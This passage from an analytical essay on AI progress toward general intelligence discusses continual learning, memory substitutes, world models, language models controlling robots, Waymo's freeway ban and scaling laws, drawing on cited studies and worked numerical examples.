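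Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one. Nobody learns to play by reading the instructions, however good they become. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, though he has since shortened his forecasts.

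The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment that people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. He thought that some extra training would have solved Patel's podcast problems, and that a lack of learning on the job was usually not why agents failed at programming. The failures on OSWorld 2.0 support this last point, since agents lost track of the user's conditions within a single task.

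By December 2025, AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In the essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a company can teach a model Excel once and then run millions of copies, so training it in advance could be worthwhile even if it can also learn on the job.

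Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the plasticity study, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents their more general argument, the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is an approximation and needs constant updating. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed aim to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

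Their premise is hard to dispute. Luna could not have learned next month's prices, or which customer would complain on Friday, from any training data. Something in the system therefore has to change, but it need not be the weights. The system can store a new price in a note, though it couldn't store a skill like playing the saxophone that way.

Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish this, because they didn't test whether networks could still do tasks they were no longer being trained on. In the bird example, ordinary gradient descent caused the forgetting by changing a weight that both tasks used, and continual backpropagation still relies on gradient descent.

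### A score of zero for storing memories

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck to AGI. It is the only one of the ten abilities they assess in which GPT-5 scored zero.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
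| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Four of the points for storage are for making associations, such as remembering a user's preference and applying it later without a reminder. Three are for recalling the gist of stories and events, and three for repeating something exactly after a delay.

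Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that an AI with 90 points in total but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that their equal weighting hides this problem, because points for speed can make up for a complete lack of memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers other ways to combine the scores, including the geometric mean, which drops sharply if any score is close to zero. For example, GPT-5's scores within memory retrieval were 67% for fluency and 0% for avoiding false memories, which gives an ordinary average of 33.5% but a geometric mean of 0.1%.

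The score of zero for storage also depends on what counts as part of the AI. An AI that saves notes in a text file can reproduce a sequence exactly after any delay and read a user's preferences at the start of every session. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Brockman treats the location of a memory as a detail, so a file of notes would count by his standard.

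### Substitutes for learning

Developers have several ways to give a model access to past experience.

| Substitute | What it does | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Keeps the whole record in the model's input | The input has a maximum length, and longer inputs cost more to process |
| Notes and files | The model writes down what it expects to need | It can't always tell what will matter, and some skills are hard to put into words |
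| Compaction | Replaces older text with a summary | The summary may omit something important |
| Retrieval | Searches old records and adds the best matches to the input | A useful record may not resemble the current question |
| Frequent retraining | Adds newer material to the weights at intervals | It is too slow for yesterday's correction, and private knowledge is not in public data |

Patel saw compaction fail when he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After compaction, the agent often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

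These substitutes can still be powerful. Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was preserved. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on six kinds of work. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and the column showing whether a review is verified is named "vrf". The model scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so it helps to remember these quirks. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

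To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has a gain of 25%.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
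| Programming agent with compaction | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Retrieval of the ten most relevant memories | not tested | 20.2% |
| Notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| A "playbook" that the system updates after each task | not tested | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record in context beats dedicated memory systems. The figures for notes support this, but retrieval did as well as the full record on gain, and many of the margins of error overlap. The test also favours long context, because each sequence contains only tens of tasks, and a year's work would be much harder to fit.

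The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Systems often kept early wrong conclusions after feedback had contradicted them. In a task about comparing medical studies, no system learned much, apparently because of misleading correlations in the data. Newer models may do better, but in this test the larger Claude Opus 4.7 improved less than Sonnet 4.6.

### Frequent retraining

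*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tests whether developers can update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer web pages. Its results are more encouraging than those of earlier research on continual learning, which usually trained a network on completely separate sets of data. New collections of web pages overlap with old ones, so training on them also repeats some of what the model has already learned. Performance levelled off within the first third of training, which suggests that short, regular runs would be enough.

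In another comment on Patel's essay, one of the writers of the AI 2027 scenario describes a future in which companies train their models on more data, including experience from real work, every week and eventually every day. The commenter expects this to be a clumsy stopgap until better methods arrive.

Constantly changing the weights has a less obvious drawback. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's test results, safety reviews and any outside approvals apply only to one exact set of weights. If the weights change every night, the previous day's safety review no longer covers the model in use.

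### Changing the weights during use

Some systems already change their weights while in use, but many undo the changes after each problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts such adaptation as continual learning only if it persists and affects later behaviour. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes some newer methods that give a model a periodic "sleep" phase, which transfers experience from its context into its weights.

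*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through context with learning through weights. The team includes Mirzadeh and Shojaee, whose tests with kiwis and the Tower of Hanoi had cast doubt on models' reasoning. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of tasks in each of four settings. The model learned by keeping records of past attempts in its context, by reinforcement learning on a small set of added weights, or by both. It made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before letting it learn from them, so the score reflects what it had carried over from earlier tasks.

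| What could change | Repairing a software library | Managing files | Simulated laboratory | Correcting database queries | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone raised the success rate by 20.6 percentage points, and weight updates alone raised it by 8.2. Adding weight updates to the best context method gained only another 2.2 points, not much more than the statistical uncertainty. But weight updates raised the average with all four context methods tested, in one case by 6.3 points. A different way of updating the weights did slightly worse on its own than no learning.

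With the records, the model spent less time looking up things it had already found out, but it also skipped checks that each new task still required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a single test query. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. Facts may therefore be easier to keep in text, while good habits benefit from changes to the weights. However, the reinforcement learning needed an automatic grader for every attempt, which a shop manager doesn't have.

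*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on another small model and finds that none is best at everything. One test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Automatically rewriting the model's instructions taught it the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so new text can interfere with old knowledge even when the weights stay the same. A training method that pulls the model towards its previous answers lowered its score on unchanged facts even more, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that update weights, reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best, but it made the model worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards depend largely on chance.

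In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan had a model with 27 billion weights edit itself without gradient descent. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model examined its failures on maths problems and found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of tokens. It then changed its weights to weaken that pattern, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026) thinks in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that people may one day regard the work as a major turning point. So far, though, the model has corrected a fault, which is a much smaller change than learning a job.

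### The words a child hears

A correction from a manager is only one example, so a model that learns on the job has to learn a lot from very little data. Children seem to be far better at this. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Meta's Llama 3, a language model from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 150,000 times as many. Some children hear many more words than others, but not enough to close the gap.

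One objection is that words are a small part of a child's experience. By a rough estimate, the eyes together send the brain a megabyte per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received nearly 60 trillion bytes. Llama 3's training text also comes to 60 trillion bytes, at four bytes per token. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't account for the whole difference.

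The comparison also leaves out what each learner starts with and how much it learns. Evolution has given the child a brain suited to learning language, while the network starts from random weights. The network also learns several languages, programming and a good deal of law and medicine, which together is more than any ten-year-old knows.

For on-the-job learning, the amount of pretraining matters less than how well the model learns afterwards. After pretraining on far more text than any person reads, Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn most levels of unfamiliar games. An employer would have little reason to care that a model was trained on trillions of words if it could learn a job from a few weeks of corrections and still do it a year later.

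## Acting in the physical world

Small children also learn a great deal without being told, for example that a full cup spills when it tips. Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models lack such knowledge and that a house cat understands the physical world better than they do. He is now developing an alternative at his company, AMI Labs.

### Why pixels are harder to predict than words

According to AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), learning to predict has worked very well for language. But data from cameras and other sensors are continuous, high-dimensional and noisy, and much of what the sensors record is unpredictable.

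A language model can give every possible next token a probability because there are often only about 100,000 of them. A small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels. The number of possible pictures therefore has more than 473,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for every picture that might come next.

A simple approach is to train a network to predict one value per pixel by minimizing the squared error. Suppose a tossed coin has a bright side and a dark side. A pixel in the middle of the coin will be bright (1) half the time and dark (0) the other half. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, so the network predicts a grey coin, which never occurs.

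Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, avoid the grey coin by producing one possible outcome, and they can make convincing video. But in slides for an April 2026 talk, LeCun (2026) groups them with language models as generative systems, which must predict every detail. A model that generates video of a street has to draw each leaf on the trees, although the leaves make no difference to a driver. LeCun adds that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with this kind of data.

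### Planning with predicted representations

LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a camera image into a list of numbers called a representation. A second, the predictor, takes that representation and a possible action, and predicts the representation of the next image. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's output for the actual next image. If a coin is tossed onto a table, for example, the encoder can leave out which side lands up, since nobody can predict that, and keep the fact that the coin is on the table.

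The encoder could produce the same numbers for every image. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is a penalty that grows when the representations of different images are too similar.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Suppose the representation is just the gripper's position in centimetres, and the goal is (3, 4). Three movements would take the gripper to (3, 0), (2, 3) or (5, 5). The squared distances from these positions to the goal are 16, 2 and 5, so the system chooses the second movement. It then encodes the new image and plans again.

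This approach departs less from deep learning than LeCun's criticism might suggest. Both networks learn by gradient descent, and MuZero and EfficientZero had already searched with learned models that did not predict pixels. Even if LeCun is right that language models need a different training objective, the replacement would still be deep learning.

LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested the design on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Their model first learned to predict the representations of hidden parts of videos. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It could then identify short actions, such as pushing an object from left to right, with 77.3% accuracy. Its five best guesses about what a cook would do next included the right answer 39.7% of the time.

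The researchers then trained a version that could predict the effects of actions, using only 62 hours of robot video. It controlled robot arms in new places, without training on the particular task. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. Choosing an action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a planner that generated video. But people had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals, such as the cup in the gripper, so the system did not work out the stages of the task itself.

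A later model by LeCun and others, LeWorldModel, has only about 15 million weights. French Tech Journal reports that it learns directly from pixels and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models. These results support the claim that leaving out detail saves computing power, but they still fall far short of a cat's abilities.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Another limitation of video and text is that they record what happened, whereas an agent needs to predict what would happen if it acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: observing which things occur together, knowing what an action would cause, and imagining how a past event would have turned out if someone had acted differently.

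Suppose a network watches videos of people carrying 200 pots. People usually carry heavy pots with two hands and light ones with one.

| | Two hands | One hand |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy pots | 9 drops in 90 (10%) | 4 drops in 10 (40%) |
| Light pots | 0 drops in 10 (0%) | 3 drops in 90 (3%) |
| All pots | 9 drops in 100 (9%) | 7 drops in 100 (7%) |

Overall, people drop more pots when they use two hands, so a robot that relied on this correlation would use one hand. It would then drop about 22% of the pots. If it carried every pot with two hands, it would drop only 5%, the average of 10% and 0%, because half of the pots are heavy. Using two hands is much safer for every kind of pot, and people drop more pots that way only because they use two hands for the difficult ones.

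The third level is harder still. Suppose someone drops a heavy pot while carrying it with one hand. Would it have fallen if they had used two? Nobody can carry the same pot both ways at the same moment, so even a perfect experiment can only narrow the chance to between 0% and 25%. It is 25% if every pot that would fall with two hands would also fall with one, and 0% if no pot would fall both ways.

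Marcus's complaint that deep learning does not separate causation from correlation is therefore fair for a network that learns only by observing. But an agent can experiment. If the robot chooses at random whether to use one hand or two, its choice no longer depends on the weight of the pot, and it will drop the pot about 22% of the time with one hand and 5% with two. A programming agent runs a similar experiment when it changes one line of code and reruns the tests. Language models can also gain some knowledge of causes without acting, because they are trained on descriptions of other people's experiments.

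V-JEPA 2's robot data fall in between. They include actions, but people chose these while operating the robots remotely. If an operator knew that a pot was heavy but the cameras didn't show it, a model trained on the recordings could make the mistake in the table.

### Does a general agent need a world model?

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a general agent must have a world model. A world model gives the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. An agent that learns by acting might acquire only a large set of useful habits, and under those assumptions, habits without a world model would not make it general.

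The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a button opens a door with probability p, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals, opening the door more than k times in the next 100 presses or opening it at most k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it chose. A perfect agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it prefers "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 70, p is about 0.7.

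This works even with a fairly poor agent. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses the less likely goal, but never one that is less than half as likely as the other. Its choices become unreliable near k = 70, but the experimenter can still use them to estimate p to within about two or three percentage points. Since the experimenter can work out p from the agent's choices alone, the agent must contain that information in some form.

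The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- **The environment** has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, and the agent can get from any situation to any other.
- **The agent** sees everything relevant about its situation and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- **Its competence** covers every goal in a large class, including long sequences of smaller goals. For each one, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

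An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that general agents contain one even if they see only part of their situation and may choose at random. This version of the result also requires less general competence from the agent.

On this evidence, LeCun is right that a general agent needs a world model, but the theorem doesn't specify how the agent must acquire it. If training made a language model competent at enough goals, its weights would have to contain a world model, even if no engineer had designed a place for one. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any current system is general enough for the result to apply. And an agent's model covers the environment it has mastered, whereas the physical world keeps producing situations that nobody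 has met before.

### Robots on a production line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, using a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. The robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), a second model kept track of the workflow, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

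凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long the task took or how fast the line moved. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time. The test is good evidence about routine work but provides little evidence about unusual situations, because engineers design production lines to prevent them, with the same parts arriving in the same bins all day.

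The model also did more varied work in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids. Its success rates on more than 200 tasks were 30% to 100% higher than those of an earlier system, depending on the type of task.

### Language models with bodies

General-purpose language models can control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs they wrote. The test then used ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

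GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks it never failed: playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking the robot to its destination. Every model succeeded at the walking task every time.

The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Most five-year-olds would find the laundry easier than the abacus. The models adapted well to new rooms, so their main difficulty was handling awkward objects.

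Tests on real robots also show rapid progress from a low level. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the company XDOF in which models control two robot arms in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

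Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such tests. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models took the top two places in the paper's ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that token-based models simply do not work with such data. A weaker version of his objection still has support. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller, which handles much of the continuous, noisy part of the problem.

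Results from a simulated contest called RoboColiseum showed a similar division of strengths. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than the best specialised system at handling objects, for example when opening doors or pouring. Noisy or partly blocked camera images also lowered their scores.

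In one of the contest's tasks, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Any language model could have written that advice if asked how to carry a pot. The model had the knowledge in words but did not use it when choosing a grip, which is close to what LeCun means.

More training data sometimes solves problems that seemed to need a new invention. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an engineer describes setting tasks, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require a sense of touch. Robots completed them within months using only cameras. People had remotely guided the robots through each task hundreds of times, and a network learned from the recordings. A person, however, would not need hundreds of demonstrations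 to learn to spread peanut butter.

### Waymo's crashes and its construction sites

Robotaxis have operated far more in uncontrolled conditions than humanoid robots have. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

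On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction incident involved no collision or injuries. The company also stopped using freeways in other states.

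The state's main concern was that such mistakes kept happening. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, lists six occasions in April, five of them on the same day, when Waymos drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents. It later returned to the freeways, and its cars drove into another closure. Like the repairs to KataGo, the correction did not cover every form of the problem.

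The crash record and the ban are compatible, because an average over millions of miles is a poor measure of how the cars handle rare situations. If a certain kind of closure comes up once every ten million miles, 270 million miles would include only about 27 of them. The cars could get all 27 wrong without changing the injury statistics, as long as nobody was hurt. Nearly all of the miles are ordinary driving, which the cars have practiced a vast amount.

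Shared software makes rare mistakes more serious because every Waymo running the same version may misread the same sign on the same night, whereas a person who misreads a sign is usually the only one to do so. But a successful correction also reaches every car at once. People drive into closed work zones too, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often they do so per mile.

### Is physical skill part of general intelligence?

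Whether failing at laundry counts against AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, leave physical skills out.

There is a good reason to leave bodily skill out of general intelligence. A physicist who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent, and a robot with better hands might manage the laundry without any change to the model controlling it. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, treats robots as tools that language models can use like any other, though it notes that the models are slow to issue commands. If robots are tools, poor results with a bad robot are only weak evidence about the model's intelligence. Forecasts about jobs, however, still have to include physical work such as nursing and plumbing.

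Knowledge of how the physical world works is harder to exclude than dexterity, because the paralysed physicist still has it. Researchers could test the two separately by letting an AI watch a kitchen through a camera and direct a person who does exactly as instructed. If the dishes ended up in the rack, the robot's earlier failures would be mostly due to its hands and controllers. If the AI told the person to lift a heavy pot by its rim, that would show a gap in its physical knowledge, which better hands would not fix.

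Driving is already something like this test, because a self-driving car doesn't need fingers and Waymo's cars steer and brake very well. The Waymo on Highway 280 had the physical skill to stay behind the patrol cars. Even a human driver who had never seen police hold back traffic would probably have guessed what the officers wanted.

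## Whether more scale closes the gaps

The scaling hypothesis is that weaknesses like these will shrink as developers train larger networks on more data with more computing power. Its strongest form is that scaling alone is enough to reach AGI.

The best-known argument for relying on computing power is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Over 70 years of AI research, Sutton wrote, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, fast search beat programs that imitated how strong players think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton recommended search and learning, since both keep improving as computers get faster.

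Sutton did not claim that making language models bigger would be enough, though people often cite the essay in support of doing so. The history he describes also has exceptions. For example, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition used convolution, a design based on its inventors' knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Researchers call this error the loss, or log-perplexity. To compute it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in a text, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.46.

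In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of weights, and A/N^0.34 is the error that comes from the network's limited size. A is 406.4.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^0.28 is the error that comes from limited data. B is 410.7.
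- E is 1.69, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many of each, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. This halves the reducible error, the part above E, from 0.247 to 0.124. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving the error takes about a hundred times as much computing, and halving it again would take about another hundredfold increase.

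The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training it took about as much computing as training Chinchilla, yet the formula predicts a higher loss for it, 1.99. Companies now use even more data for each weight. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the leading models train up to 100 times past the point Chinchilla's formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

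In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the DeepMind paper's charts and found that the published formula fit them poorly. Their corrected formula has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 and an E of 1.82. With these values, a hundredfold increase in computing removes 56% of the reducible error instead of half, so the overall result is similar. But the original formula's prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is below the corrected minimum, so E is not a well-established limit.

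A scaling law is a pattern in experiments, and no theory guarantees that it will continue. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider scaling laws one of the more useful signals for forecasters. They also find that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data about how soon AGI will come.

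### Why the loss does not predict particular abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and more training raises the probability a model gives the right answers from 1% to 99%. The model has gone from useless to excellent at multiplication, but its loss has fallen by only (4.61 − 0.01)/10,000, or about 0.0005. Predicting punctuation better could lower the loss by more than that.

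In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's, which were measured on a different kind of text.

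Matching abilities to losses is much easier in hindsight. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone who knew in 2022 that a model would reach a loss of 0.76 could not have predicted that it would prove theorems before it could load a washing machine.

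### The doubters' case

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. In the report's survey of 475 people, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, and they had chosen to take part, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for AI researchers in general. The question's wording is a bigger problem. A respondent who thought that larger pretraining runs would fall short but that adding reinforcement learning would succeed could have answered either way, depending on whether they regarded reinforcement learning as a current approach or a new one. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was only about six months old when the report came out.

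Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, give a detailed argument for such doubts. They accept that scaling brings predictable gains, but say that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, which already have precise concepts and rules. They think that in other fields, where models learn from an enormous amount of disorganised text, more text won't supply the missing concepts. They also object to the energy that ever larger models use.

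They propose writing the concepts down explicitly, for example in a knowledge graph, which stores facts and the relations between them. The graph might include the facts that grapefruit juice blocks a certain enzyme and that this enzyme breaks down a certain cholesterol drug. A program could combine them into a training question about what happens when a patient takes the drug with grapefruit juice. The answer is that the drug builds up in the blood. Small models, each trained on one field in this way, would then work together.

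Belova and colleagues describe a real pattern, but their explanation for it may be wrong. Mathematics and programming also have automatic checks, which provide verifiable rewards. If these checks explain the success, a better way to check medical answers would help more than a better catalogue of medical concepts. The two explanations are hard to separate because a field precise enough for a program to check usually has precise concepts too.

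### How agents became useful in late 2025

Rob Wiblin observes that agents became useful in late 2025 although nobody had made visible progress on the problems that were supposed to be holding them back, such as learning on the job. This is awkward for people who doubt that more scale will close the gaps.

Programmers noticed the change too. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were incremental improvements that crossed an "invisible capability line", suddenly putting many much harder programming problems within reach. Yann Dubois of OpenAI says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that progress felt sudden because reliability had crossed a threshold.

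A small gain in accuracy per step can make an agent worth using, even if it has learned nothing that anyone would call a new ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one error ruins it. If an agent's accuracy per step rises from 97% to 99%, its chance of completing the task rises from 22% to 61%. Suppose also that checking the agent's work takes half as long as doing the task by hand, and that a person has to redo failed attempts. Using the agent then saves time only if it succeeds on more than half of its attempts, which it does at 99% accuracy per step but not at 97%.

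Lists of missing abilities are therefore a poor guide to when AI becomes useful. But the missing abilities may still matter for AGI. Programming suits agents that lack them, because it gives quick feedback and much of what an agent needs to remember is in the files. Running a shop or a café has neither advantage, and Andon Labs' AI managers were still losing money on one of each months after agents had become useful to programmers.

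### Gains that the loss does not show

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, in OpenAI's figures, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time, so most of the improvement must have come after pretraining.

The figures for individual models support this. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 compares them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores in the last column come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks.

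| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model and predicted code better than the others, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all having a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

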